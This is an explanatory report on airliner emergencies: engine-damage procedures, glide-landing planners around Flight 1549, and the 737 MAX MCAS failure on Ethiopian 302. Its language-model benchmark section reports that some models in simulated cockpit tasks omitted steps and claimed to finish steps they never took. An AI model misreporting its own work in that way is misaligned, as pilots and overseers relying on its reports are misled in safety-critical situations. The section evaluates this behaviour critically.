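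The analysis found 205 possible failures when the crew judge the damage severe and 213 when they do not. The two lists overlap heavily because the procedures share most of their tasks. Communication failures were the largest group, with 77 on the first list and 76 on the second. One example is a pilot who notices an abnormal reading and does not say so. The most common single type was leaving out an action, with 45 and 49 cases, while wrong selections made up only 6 and 9.

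These numbers depend on how finely the researchers divided the tasks, and they do not measure how often crews make each mistake. The researchers rated most of the failures as unlikely and moderately serious, and none as both likely and life-threatening. The ratings relied heavily on one pilot's judgment, and Muan casts doubt on some of them. The study rates choosing the wrong thrust lever, fuel switch or fire switch as unlikely, and as risking injury but not death. But if both engines are damaged, shutting down the better one could remove the thrust keeping the aircraft in the air.

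The proposed remedies would automate much of the diagnosis. A display would show that an engine was damaged, in red or amber depending on how badly, and bring up the matching checklist. Lights would guide the pilots to the right controls in the right order. The aircraft would calculate its performance from engine data, and the crew would accept or reject the figures. It could also list nearby airports according to which ones it could still reach. The suggestions for preventing pilots from using the wrong lever or switch were mostly more training and better cross-checking.

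Most of these ideas depend on software diagnosing the failure correctly. If it identified the wrong engine as failed, it could display the checklist and light the controls for that engine, and a startled crew would have less reason to question the mistake than if they had made it themselves. The researchers warn that new technology can introduce new failures, and call for testing across different scenarios. They also assume in their analysis that a suitable runway is within reach and a safe landing is possible, which was not true for Flight 1549.

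A more modest safeguard would compare the two engines whenever a pilot moved to shut one down, and warn the crew if the other looked worse. It would not have to identify the type of damage. But the comparison could be wrong if the strike had damaged the sensors, and the crew would soon stop trusting a warning that often appeared during correct shutdowns.

### Language models as copilots

Leaving out steps is also the main weakness of the AI systems that researchers have tested on emergency procedures. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in a simulated cockpit. Its 73 tasks are based on the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. They include engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that will not extend.

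The model acts as the pilot who monitors the systems while a human, in theory, flies the aircraft. It reads instruments and sets switches by calling software functions. Some of the aircraft's condition is hidden from it. In a cabin fire, for example, the model cannot look up whether the fire is out and has to rely on the warning light, which turns off only after the right steps.

A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal in the procedure without breaking a safety rule. The tasks include 259 such rules, such as not opening the air vents during a cabin fire and not shutting down the working engine. Undoing a forbidden action does not cancel the violation, and the simulation does not signal when the model breaks a rule. The models had no handbook or checklist and relied on what they had learned in training.

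Each model attempted each task three times. The table gives results for six of the 12, all in percent.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Runs with no safety violation | Tasks where all three runs succeeded | Success, in-flight engine failure on the twin | Success, electrical fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6 | 97.3 | 53.4 | 97.2 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4 | 99.5 | 42.5 | 86.1 | 0 |
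| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9 | 90.4 | 50.7 | 100 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0 | 96.3 | 41.1 | 91.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1 | 96.8 | 28.8 | 72.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3 | 79.9 | 2.7 | 30.6 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Across all 12 models, two thirds of the 1,604 failed runs achieved the critical goals but left something else undone. Only 20 completed the whole procedure and failed purely because of a safety violation. Some of the omissions would matter little in a real aircraft, so the success rates may make the models look more dangerous than they are. It is more worrying that even the best model succeeded three times in a row on only about half the tasks, so one good demonstration is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

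The task in the engine-failure column is the closest to the decision at Muan, because the model has to identify the failed engine and shut it down. The best models nearly always got it right, but their task was much easier than the Jeju Air crew's. One engine had failed and the other was healthy, the instruments were accurate, and the test limited the number of turns a model could take but not the time. None of the tasks involves two damaged engines.

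Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs of four models that show their reasoning. In 54 percent of them, the model, without giving a reason, left out a step it had carried out in another run of the same kind of scenario or reversed a correct setting. In 39 percent, it gave a reason for departing from the handbook. In others, it misread an instrument or reported finishing a step it had never taken.

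DeepSeek V4 Pro misdiagnosed one electrical fire. It left the standby battery switched on, so the fire kept burning. It checked the warning light five more times, and the light was on each time. The warning was correct, but the model reasoned that the light might stay on until a reset. It then opened the vents, restored the power and ended the task with the warning still showing.

Failures without a stated reason fell from 526 in the weakest of the four models to 114 in the strongest, while failures with a stated reason stayed between 117 and 164. Several models made the same mistakes for the same plausible reasons. When an engine caught fire on the Piper, three of the four closed a cooling flap to starve the fire of air, although the handbook says to open it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 percent of runs on the tasks where such shared mistakes were common, against 80 percent on a comparison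 set that was equally hard for the weakest models. An on-screen checklist, like the one the Southampton researchers propose, might prevent many of these errors, but the benchmark did not test the models with one.

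## Choosing where to land without engine power

An aircraft that has lost all thrust gets one attempt at landing, and the crew have to choose where to land while losing the height they need to get there. Airline pilots have had little practice at this. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the accident report on US Airways Flight 1549, the airline's simulator exercise for a double engine failure started at 25,000 feet and always ended with one engine running again, so the pilots never had to choose where to land.

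### From the strike to the river

Flight 1549 left LaGuardia Airport in New York on January 15, 2009, with 155 people on board. At 15:27:11, it hit geese at 2,818 feet, about 4.5 miles north-northwest of the airport. The left engine's fan slowed from 82 percent of its rated speed to 35 percent, and the right engine's fan slowed to 15 percent.

The aircraft kept climbing on its momentum for another 19 seconds, to about 3,060 feet, while its speed fell to 185 knots. Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who had taken the controls from the first officer 12 seconds after the strike, then had to lower the nose to keep a safe flying speed. In the next 40 seconds the aircraft lost about 1,400 feet. By a rough energy calculation, about 440 feet of that loss went into gaining 25 knots, and the rest went into the glide and a left turn.

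Twenty-two seconds after the strike, Sullenberger radioed that they had lost thrust in both engines and were turning back to LaGuardia. The controller gave him a heading and then offered runway 13. Fifty-nine seconds after the strike, with the aircraft at about 1,650 feet, Sullenberger answered, "we're unable. we may end up in the Hudson."

The controller kept looking for runways, offering LaGuardia's runway 31 and then runway 4. Sullenberger asked about Teterboro, a New Jersey airport about 9.5 miles from the bird strike, and the controller cleared a runway there. By then the aircraft was below 1,000 feet. "We can't do it," Sullenberger replied, 2 minutes and 14 seconds after the strike, and three seconds later he told the controller they would be in the river. The controller was still offering a runway at Newark 21 seconds before touchdown. The aircraft hit the water 3 minutes and 32 seconds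 after the strike, harder than Sullenberger had intended, and everyone on board survived.

### What the simulator runs measured

Three months later, investigators and pilots went to the Airbus training center in Toulouse to find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. They set a simulator to match the wind, temperature and aircraft weight in the accident, and started each run shortly before the engines failed. They flew 20 runs toward an airport and discarded five because of bad data or simulator faults.

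Eight of the remaining 15 attempts ended in a successful landing after an immediate turn. Runway 13 at LaGuardia had the highest success rate, with five landings in seven attempts, compared with two in six for runway 22 and one in two for Teterboro. Unlike a crew in a real bird strike, the pilots knew beforehand what would happen and how they would respond. To account for this, the turn was delayed by 35 seconds in one run to runway 13, and the attempt failed.

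The NTSB concluded that ditching on the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival. A single simulator run with a delayed turn is weak evidence for that, and investigators could easily have flown more. The runs with an immediate turn are better evidence. Briefed pilots still missed the runway in seven of those 15 attempts, so a crew who needed even 10 seconds to understand what had happened would probably have done worse. Missing the runway would have meant coming down in one of the most densely populated places in the United States.

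Ditching in the river was also risky. In another set of simulator runs, pilots tried to touch down on the water at the shallow angle that Airbus had assumed when it certified the A320 for ditching, and 11 of 12 attempts came in too steeply. If falling short of a runway would kill nearly everyone on board, the river is the better choice whenever the chance of surviving a ditching exceeds the chance of reaching the runway. With an immediate turn, the chance of reaching a runway was around one half, or perhaps 70 percent for runway 13. After a delay it dropped sharply, and Sullenberger's decision then looks right on any plausible estimate of the chance of surviving a ditching.

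### How a planner picks a runway

The case for automation is that a computer would not have needed the delay. In *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, Atkins ran the recorded data from Flight 1549 through a landing planner that her group had written in 2004 and 2005. She changed nothing in the software except the gliding figures, which she set for the A320. She presented the results in April 2010, a few weeks before the NTSB adopted its report.

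The planner starts with the aircraft's position, height, heading and speed, the wind, and a database of US airports. It works out the glide footprint by extending the best possible glide in each of the main directions and marking where the aircraft would reach the ground. It then excludes any runway that is outside that area or too short or narrow for the aircraft. If no runways remain, it relaxes its requirements and searches again.

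It then scores the runways that remain. Eight factors go into the score, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

Score = 0.15 × (length + width + instrument approach + distance inside the footprint's edge) + 0.10 × (headwind + lack of crosswind + surface + repair facilities)

A perfect runway scores 1. All four of LaGuardia's landing directions were 7,000 feet long and 150 feet wide, so their ranking that day depended on the wind, which blew from the northwest at about 13 knots. Runway 31 faced almost straight into the wind and scored 0.99. Runway 13, the same strip used in the opposite direction, had a tailwind and scored 0.90. Runways 4 and 22 had a crosswind and scored 0.86 and 0.84.

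The planner first looks for a path to the runway with the highest score. It uses a result that the mathematician Lester Dubins published in 1957. If a vehicle has a minimum turning radius and must leave one point and arrive at another in given directions, its shortest route has at most three pieces, each a straight line or a turn at that radius. The planner calculates how much height the aircraft would lose along this route. If the aircraft does not have that much height, no other route to the runway will work, and the planner tries the next runway. If the aircraft would arrive too high, the planner lengthens the final approach or adds an S-shaped turn. The calculation took less than a second on an ordinary computer of the time.

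Two numbers largely decide the answer. Atkins assumed that the A320 would glide 2.5 nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of height, or about 7.5 miles from 3,000 feet. LaGuardia was well inside that distance, but the aircraft was flying away from it and had to turn around. The radius of a turn is

r = V² / (g tan φ),

where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. Because the speed enters as a square, a modest increase makes the turn much wider. Turning also makes the glide steeper, since the wings have to produce extra lift. A simple estimate divides the glide ratio's benefit by the same factor as the extra lift, which at 35 degrees of bank is about 1.22.

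The table applies this to a half turn from 3,026 feet. One column uses Atkins's assumptions, and the other uses the NTSB's best-glide speed for the aircraft, 223 knots, and the corresponding 17-to-1 glide ratio.

| | Atkins's planner | Best-glide speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 160 knots | 223 knots |
| Glide per 1,000 feet of height | 2.5 nautical miles | 2.8 nautical miles |
| Turn radius at 35 degrees of bank | 0.53 nautical miles | 1.03 nautical miles |
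| Length of a half turn | 1.7 nautical miles | 3.25 nautical miles |
| Height lost in the half turn | about 820 feet | about 1,420 feet |
| Straight glide left afterwards | 5.5 nautical miles | 4.5 nautical miles |

The faster aircraft glides better in a straight line, but it loses so much altitude in the turn that it has a mile less gliding range left. It then has to turn again to line up with the runway.

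### Four seconds at a time

Atkins ran the planner from points four seconds apart along the aircraft's real track. She labelled each one by the time since the aircraft reached its highest altitude, which she treated as the moment when a system would have detected the loss of thrust. She writes in her abstract that LaGuardia remained reachable for about 16 seconds after the bird strike, but she measured time from the highest altitude, which the aircraft reached 19 seconds after the strike. The table gives the results in actual clock time, alongside the radio traffic.

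| Atkins's label | Seconds after the strike | Height | Runway the planner chose | On the radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t+4 | 23 | 3,026 feet | LaGuardia 31 | Sullenberger begins his emergency call |
| t+8 | 27 | 2,949 feet | LaGuardia 13 | The call continues |
| t+12 | 31 | 2,789 feet | LaGuardia 22 | The controller replies with a heading |
| t+16 | 35 | Lower still | None | Sullenberger repeats the heading |

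On this account, the last runway went out of reach while the two men were exchanging their first messages, more than 20 seconds before the controller offered runway 13.

The corrected timing also reconciles two studies that seem to disagree. The planner found no runway 35 seconds after the strike, and the one simulator pilot who waited 35 seconds did not reach one either.

The planner's assumed speed of 160 knots is harder to defend. Flight 1549 had its flaps retracted when the birds hit. It flew at 185 to 193 knots for a minute in the middle of the descent, and for most of the descent it was at or slightly below the lowest speed the aircraft's systems let a crew select. An A320 can safely fly at 160 knots only with some flap extended, which adds drag. Atkins therefore assumed both the tight turns of an A320 with flaps extended and nearly the long glide of one with flaps retracted.

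Some of her simplifications made the planner underestimate how far the aircraft could glide. She assumed no thrust, although the engines were still producing a little, and she ignored the height an aircraft can gain by slowing down, roughly 380 feet when it slows from 185 to 160 knots. She called the overall result conservative, but it may not be. The planner still found runway 22 reachable after a 31-second delay, whereas the simulator pilots reached it in only two of six attempts after turning at once. The planner was probably optimistic, and the pilots probably flew worse paths than they could have.

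The planner's order of preference is also questionable. At 23 seconds it chose runway 31, with a short final approach, because of the headwind. Runway 13 must have been the easier target, since four seconds later the planner could still reach it with enough height to add a mile of straight approach. Distance from the edge of the footprint is the only factor in the score that accounts for falling short, and it has no more weight than runway width. A crew without engines would readily accept a 13-knot tailwind to gain a few hundred feet of spare height.

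### An instant answer and an irrevocable turn

Atkins believed that such a tool could have brought the aircraft back to LaGuardia undamaged. The aircraft's computers already held the height, the wind, the terrain and the position of every nearby runway, but William Langewiesche complained in a book about the flight that they gave the crew no help with the hardest decision. In Atkins's proposal, the display would show a path to a runway and how much height the aircraft would have to spare on arrival. The pilot would accept or reject the path, and controllers would see it at the same moment. On the actual flight, the controller never heard the "mayday" in Sullenberger's radio call because another pilot was transmitting.

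Software could plausibly have suggested a turn toward runway 13 in time. Both engines were visibly slowing within three seconds of the strike. If software had recognized the failure after five seconds and suggested the turn after six, the crew would have had about 20 seconds to accept it. In the simulator, pilots who turned immediately reached that runway in five of seven attempts, without guidance along the way.

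But a planner shortens only the decision, and recognizing how much thrust has been lost is the slower part. The NTSB's 35 seconds allowed time for both. Flight 1549's engines had not stopped, and more than a minute after the strike Sullenberger remarked that the left one was "coming back up a little bit". Software that waited to be sure would have taken as long as he did, while acting sooner would sometimes mean turning back an aircraft that had enough power to carry on.

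Sullenberger explained his decision at the NTSB's public hearing, in testimony that Atkins reproduces. He said he had to be right about LaGuardia because turning toward it "would have been an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options". He would have been crossing Manhattan, too low to choose another landing site.

The planner's score barely accounts for errors in the predicted glide. If damage or an unexpected wind made the real glide 10 percent shorter than predicted, an aircraft gliding 7.5 nautical miles would come down about 4,600 feet short, which is most of the length of a LaGuardia runway. On a long, straight river, the same error would only move the touchdown point upstream or downstream. A planner could account for this by checking what lies under the last mile of each path and how late the crew could still change to another site.

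Atkins's planner could not have chosen the Hudson, because its database held only runways, with no terrain, water or buildings. From 35 seconds onward, it would have reported that the aircraft had to land off an airport, without suggesting where.

Even knowing that no runway was in reach might have helped the crew a great deal. For more than two minutes after the last runway went out of reach, according to the planner's calculations, the crew and the controller discussed LaGuardia, Teterboro and Newark, while the first officer worked on a restart that could not succeed. A reliable message that they could not reach a runway would have given them nearly three minutes to prepare for landing on the water. Such a message is also less risky than a suggested route, since a pilot who is already looking at a river loses little by believing it.

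### Pilots with and without guidance

An experiment can at least partly settle whether pilots would fly a computed path better than one they chose themselves. In *Effectiveness of Adaptive Flight Planning in the Occurrence of Total Loss*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, Avrenli (2015) tested 12 airline pilots, six on the A320 and six on the Boeing 737, in full-motion simulators of the kind airlines use for training.

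Airbus and Boeing do not publish the aerodynamic data that a conventional planner needs, so Avrenli measured how far each aircraft glided in the simulators at different speeds and flap settings. Avrenli's planner divides a possible path into straight and curved segments, adds up the height lost in each, and repeats the calculation for every runway and every permitted speed in steps of five knots. It picks the combination that loses the least height. Most predictions were within 5 percent of the height the aircraft lost in the simulator, and the errors were on the safe side.

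The five scenarios were set at Amsterdam and Istanbul. In each, both engines failed after takeoff, two or three nautical miles beyond the runway and between 1,750 and 2,950 feet up. Each pilot first flew all five with a free choice of runway, then flew them again while somebody read out headings, bank angles and speeds from the computed path.

| Aircraft and flaps | Safe landings, pilot's own choice | Safe landings, guided |
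|---|---|---|
| A320, takeoff flaps | 9 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| A320, flaps retracted | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 737, takeoff flaps | 5 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| 737, flaps retracted | 0 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Total | 16 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The A320 pilots who crashed with takeoff flaps had mostly aimed for runways that were out of range. With the flaps retracted, several flew at 225 knots, the best-glide speed in the Airbus checklist. The checklist's advice was written for a long, straight glide from high altitude, but the best speed for these short, curving returns was 205 knots. At 225 knots, the turns were about 20 percent wider, and the aircraft ran out of height. Several 737 pilots also flew faster than the best speed.

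The result partly supports Atkins's choice of a slow glide. An A320 with its flaps in could not have flown at her 160 knots, but flying well below the best-glide speed was right for an aircraft that had to turn round.

The size of the improvement is less trustworthy. Avrenli started each run only about 50 feet higher than the best path required, so anything short of a nearly perfect choice ended in a crash. In a real failure, the aircraft might have thousands of feet to spare or be too low to complete even the best path, and guidance would matter less in both cases. The pilots also always flew the guided runs second, after they had already flown the same five emergencies. The runs had no wind or other traffic, and the pilots did not have to work out that the engines had failed.

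The planner also had the advantage that its glide figures came from the same simulators the pilots then flew, so the aircraft glided exactly as predicted. An A320 with dented wings and a smashed engine cowling might glide differently.

Even under these conditions, the planner was sometimes too cautious. In three of the five 737 scenarios, the aircraft started 14 to 44 feet below the height the planner calculated it would need. A cockpit system that applied those figures strictly would have shown the runway as out of reach, yet the guided pilots reached it in 17 of 18 runs. Adding a safety margin for wind and damage would rule out more reachable runways, but without one the planner would send some aircraft toward runways they could not reach. Sullenberger's objection applies most strongly to those cases.

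### Traffic, people on the ground and damage

Neither planner accounted for other aircraft. On Flight 1549, a collision warning sounded 85 seconds after the strike, when the aircraft passed close above a helicopter. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) describes a planner for aircraft without thrust that tries to avoid other traffic and crowded areas on the ground.

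The planner's test area is Washington, D.C., where an airliner and an Army helicopter collided on January 29, 2025. The researchers divided the airspace into 9,000 blocks and used the position reports that aircraft broadcast to count how often aircraft had passed through each block that afternoon and evening. Only 9.3 percent of the blocks had any traffic. Aircraft flying low by sight do not always show up in these reports, so the planner takes helicopter routes and prohibited zones from aeronautical charts.

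The software searches outward from the aircraft through many possible sequences of turns and straight segments, rather than calculating one shortest curve. It adds a penalty for time spent in busy airspace and for the number of people beneath the path. In simulated engine failures of a Cessna 182, a single-engine light aircraft, its paths had a lower combined risk than the best Dubins paths. With only the airspace risk included, it found a path in an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop.

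In Atkins's reconstruction of Flight 1549, runway 31 went out of reach within four seconds and runway 13 within the next four. A planner that takes nearly three seconds to find a traffic-free path might finish too late for the aircraft to reach the runway, unless it first computes a rough path quickly and improves it while the pilots start to turn.

The new planner also assumes that at least one landing site is within reach and that the wind is steady and known. It therefore doesn't address whether any site can be reached, which was the most important question over New York. To keep clear of a stall, it flies faster than the aircraft's best-glide speed, halfway between that speed and the fastest allowed with flaps extended, while the other two planners mostly fly slower than best glide. Each of the three has a defensible reason for its speed, but each would produce a different footprint for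 the same aircraft, and a pilot couldn't tell from the display which reasoning had been used.

Damage makes that line even less certain. For an aircraft with a jammed control surface or a torn wing, Atkins's group built paths from a list of steady conditions the aircraft could still hold, such as a descending turn at a certain speed. In 2009 she and a colleague published a method for aircraft that can no longer fly straight. These methods work only if the software has data on how the damage affects the aircraft.

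Other researchers have widened the choice of landing places by using neural networks to pick out sites or by planning glides to roads. Roads add options where runways are scarce, but landing on one can endanger drivers. On June 16, 2026, a Citation business jet lost power in both engines and made a forced landing near the airport at Laredo, Texas. According to UKFSC's *Citation Latitude 680A Accident, Laredo, Texas* (2026), one passenger died, and a motorist was among the injured.

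### A glide with height to spare

Two weeks before Laredo, a Cirrus SF50 lost its only engine over Georgia and landed uneventfully. According to the pilot's account on NTSB Reports (2026), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, an engine overheating warning came on at about 8,000 feet, soon after takeoff from Greensboro. He followed the checklist and reduced power, and held at 10,000 feet for several minutes while the temperature came down and the readings stayed normal. He then asked to climb. Seconds after he advanced the throttle, there was a loud bang and the engine lost power. Part of a turbine disk had broken through the engine's casing and was sticking out of the cowling.

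The pilot slowed to the best glide speed, declared an emergency and followed a controller's directions to Athens, where he landed without power on a 6,122-foot runway. Neither he nor his passenger was hurt. Nothing in the record suggests that software chose the airport.

Thurber (2026), in *Successful Emergency Landing after Cirrus Vision Jet Engine Failure*, reports that the engine failed at about 11,000 feet and that the jet's glide ratio is 14.7 to 1. That ratio is slightly worse than the one Atkins used for the A320, but from roughly 10,000 feet above the ground the jet could glide about 24 nautical miles, compared with 7.5 for Flight 1549. The reachable area grows with the square of that distance, so the Cirrus pilot had about ten times as much ground to choose from. Vision Jet pilots also practise gliding to a landing in the simulator during type training.

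His second advantage was the parachute. If he had seen that he would not reach Athens, he could still have pulled the handle, at least until the aircraft was low. That fallback makes it reasonable to try for a runway at odds an airliner captain would have to refuse.

Height helps a crew without engine power only if they use it to reach a landing site. In 2004 a Pinnacle Airlines regional jet lost both engines on a flight without passengers. As Avrenli recounts, several airports were within reach, but the two pilots lost too much height trying to restart an engine, and they died when the aircraft crashed near Jefferson City, Missouri. The Cirrus pilot also tried to clear his engine, which shook the aircraft violently, but by then he was already gliding toward Athens.

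## Flight controls acting on false sensor readings

On modern airliners, software moves some of the control surfaces, and a false sensor reading can make it push the nose of an otherwise sound aircraft toward the ground. In the worst cases so far, the false reading was of the angle of attack.

Envelope protection, the stall warning and, on some aircraft, software that lowers the nose automatically all use readings from the vanes beside the nose. Computers also use the angle the vanes measure to correct the airspeed and altitude, because the air pressure at the sensors changes as the nose rises. One broken vane can therefore make the airspeed and altitude on a pilot's display wrong.

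### One vane, two or three

Software that reads a single angle-of-attack vane can't compare it with another, so it will act on almost any false value. With two vanes, the software can detect that they disagree, but not which one is correct. If one reads 15 degrees and the other 74.5, the software can switch itself off or check for other signs of a fault, such as a reading that changed faster than an aircraft can pitch.

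With three angle-of-attack vanes, the system can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two. Designers often use the middle value because one bad reading can distort an average. For readings of 15, 15 and 74.5 degrees, the average is about 35, far beyond the stall angle, but the middle value is still 15.

The table assumes, for illustration, that each vane gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000. It also assumes that two failed vanes always agree, which is pessimistic.

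| Arrangement | What happens when one vane fails | Flights on which software acts on a false reading, if vanes fail independently | The same, if one failure in 100 also takes out a second vane |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vane | Software acts on the false reading | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two, compared | Software switches itself off | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5 million |
| Three, voting | Software carries on with the other two | 1 in 3.3 billion | 1 in 3.3 million |

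Comparing two vanes is slightly better at rejecting false readings than voting among three, because two bad vanes can outvote a good one. But the two-vane software shuts off whenever either vane fails, and the pilot then has to fly without it. This is acceptable if the aircraft doesn't need the function that the software provides.

The Boeing 737 MAX carried two vanes, but the software behind its two fatal crashes read only one of them on any given flight.

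### Five minutes over Addis Ababa

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, and they make the nose rise more readily at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counter this. If the angle-of-attack vane showed a high angle while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the large horizontal surface of the tail. Each activation lasted about nine seconds. If the pilot corrected it and the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS activated again, and this could repeat for as long as the reading stayed high.

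Pilots trim, or adjust, the stabilizer with a thumb switch that runs an electric motor or with a hand-turned wheel beside the seat. The control column moves the elevators, smaller hinged surfaces behind the stabilizer. A pilot can hold the nose up against a badly set stabilizer, but only by pulling hard on the column. On earlier 737s, pulling back also stopped the motor from trimming nose-down. Boeing bypassed that safeguard for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling.

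Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on March 10, 2019, with 157 people on board. The captain had 8,122 flying hours and the first officer had 361. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) shows normal readings from both angle-of-attack vanes during the takeoff run. Seconds after liftoff, the left reading jumped to 35.7 degrees, then to 74.5 degrees within three-quarters of a second. The right reading peaked at 15.3 degrees.

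The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and shook for almost the whole flight. His speed and height readings dropped below the true values, while the first officer's instruments were right. The captain's speed scale also indicated that the aircraft was dangerously slow.

The captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt. This kept MCAS off, but the autopilot was using the same vane. A computer had used the false angle to calculate a minimum safe speed above 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum permitted speed, and the autopilot lowered the nose to reach that minimum. The aircraft stopped climbing and began to descend, and after 32 seconds the autopilot disconnected. The crew had meanwhile begun to retract the flaps. Within about four seconds, the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, which removed both conditions that had prevented MCAS from activating.

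The table combines data from that report and the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). A lower stabilizer figure means more nose-down trim, and level flight at that point needed about 5 units.

| Time since the vane failed | Event | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:39 | Autopilot engages | 4.6 units |
| 1:01 | Captain orders flaps up | 4.6 |
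| 1:12 | Autopilot disconnects | 4.6 |
| 1:16 | MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 1:30 | Captain trims up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:38 | MCAS activates again | 0.4 |
| 1:44 | Captain trims up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:54 | First officer switches off the electric trim | 2.3 |
| 3:03 | First officer tries the hand wheel and cannot turn it | 2.3 |
| 4:27 | Electric trim back on; two very short presses up | 2.3 |
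| 4:37 | MCAS activates for the last time, for 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 5:00 | Recording ends | about 1 |

Boeing had told airlines in a bulletin four months earlier that crews should switch off the electric trim, and doing so did stop MCAS. Five seconds after the captain's last press, the software sent another nose-down command and the stabilizer did not move. But the crew had switched off the trim when the stabilizer was 2.7 units from where it needed to be.

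Returning the stabilizer to trim first would have taken a long press of the trim switch. The captain's nine-second input moved the stabilizer about 0.2 units a second, while MCAS moved it 0.27, so undoing each full activation took about 12 seconds of continuous pressing. Pilots normally press for two or three seconds, according to the report extracts in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. About 13 more seconds of pressing would have put the aircraft back in trim, and MCAS would not have interrupted, because it activated only after the pilot stopped pressing.

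Boeing's bulletin included a note that a crew could use the electric trim to ease the load before switching it off. The Ethiopian investigators objected that this conflicted with the checklist and the training, which told pilots to switch it off at once. They also pointed out that the emergency order issued with the bulletin did not explain that MCAS worked only with the flaps up. A crew who knew that could have prevented MCAS from activating by leaving the flaps down.

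### Why the hand wheel would not turn

With the motor off, the first officer had to turn the wheel by hand. Moving the stabilizer one unit takes 15 turns, so he needed about 40 turns. He strained at the wheel for roughly four seconds and told the captain it was not working.

The air was pressing hard on the stabilizer, and the captain increased the load by holding the elevators up, which he had to do to keep the aircraft out of a dive. He was pulling with about 100 pounds of force and could not spare a hand for the trim wheel. Boeing's training manual suggests that both pilots turn the wheel or, in extreme cases, that the crew briefly relax the column to unload the tail. Relaxing the column lets the nose drop, and the aircraft was only about 3,100 feet above the airport. Boeing's test rig for the wheel could reproduce a stabilizer error of only 1.5 units at that speed.

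The aircraft was also flying too fast. The engines stayed at takeoff power for the whole flight because the false angle had corrupted the speed data used to set thrust automatically. The autothrottle showed that it was in a standby mode but gave no warning. The aircraft passed 340 knots and reached about 375, and a second alarm sounded over the stall warning.

BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, blames the crew's failure to reduce power for much of the force on the column and the wheel, and the NTSB takes a similar view. The Ethiopian investigators disagree, because simulator pilots found the wheel extremely hard to turn even at 220 knots. Both findings can be true. The load from the air grows with the square of speed, so it would be about 2.4 times as high at 340 knots as at 220, but one pilot cannot turn the wheel even at the lower speed. Less power would have given the crew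 more time and reduced the force on the column, but it probably would not have made the hand wheel usable.

After two and a half minutes of pulling back on the control column, the captain said that the pitch was not enough and told the first officer to "put them up", apparently meaning the trim switches. The trim motor still worked at about 367 knots, and two presses of about a second each moved the stabilizer slightly nose-up, so a long press might still have saved the aircraft. Five seconds after the second press, MCAS lowered the nose for the last time, and the aircraft dived into a field, killing everyone on board.

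### Bird or wiring

Ethiopian and foreign investigators disagree about what happened to the left vane. The Ethiopian report concludes that an intermittent electrical defect from the factory cut power to the vane's heater and made the sensor fail. The aircraft was four months old, and since its second month pilots had reported erratic height and speed readings and a roll with the autopilot on. Three days before the crash, its auxiliary power unit shut itself down. The report argues that a bird strike could not explain the earlier trouble.

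The sensor's manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, compared the recorded data with the ways the part can fail. It found that the data matched no internal failure but closely matched earlier cases in which a bird had broken off part of a vane. BEA concluded from wind-tunnel tests and modelling that an impact, most likely with a bird, was the only possible scenario. The impact would also have broken the heater's wires, which accounts for the heater warning that the Ethiopian report relies on.

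No one found the vane or any bird remains. FlightGlobal reports that the Ethiopian search covered about a quarter of the runway. The NTSB replied that the search took place eight days after the crash and left out the area around the taxiway where the false readings began. Large eagles are common at the airport, and one had gone into an airliner's engine there the previous November. The published cockpit transcript does not mention a bird, although BEA complains that the Ethiopian bureau left out parts of the recording that showed the first officer in difficulty.

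The impact explanation is stronger. A failed heater lets ice form, but the air at the airport was about 16°C, and a lack of heat does not swing a vane to 74 degrees in under a second. The recorder also shows the angle changing before the heater warning. A loose connection in the sensor could produce such a jump, but the Ethiopian report does not show one that fits the data. It is reasonable to infer from the location and the damage that the object was a bird.

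If the cause was a wiring defect, better factory inspection would have prevented the crash. If a bird broke off the vane, the same thing could have happened to any 737 MAX on any takeoff, however well maintained, and only different software could have prevented the crash.

The two sides agree about MCAS itself. In a press release, BEA (2023) accepts the Ethiopian conclusions on the software and says its comments mainly concern the crew, who tried to engage the autopilot during a stall warning, did not reduce power and made only short trim inputs. It also criticizes the airline for distributing the MCAS information only through an electronic document system, without checking that pilots had understood it. The NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the crew's use of trim and thrust, and published its comments itself after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the final report.

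This criticism has some merit, since a crew following the unreliable-airspeed procedure would have disconnected the autothrottle and reduced power. But the NTSB's account depends on two pilots, one with 361 flight hours, picking the right checklist out of several amid contradictory warnings. The computer that pushed the nose down could instead have used the working vane on the other side of the aircraft.

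### The two Lion Air flights

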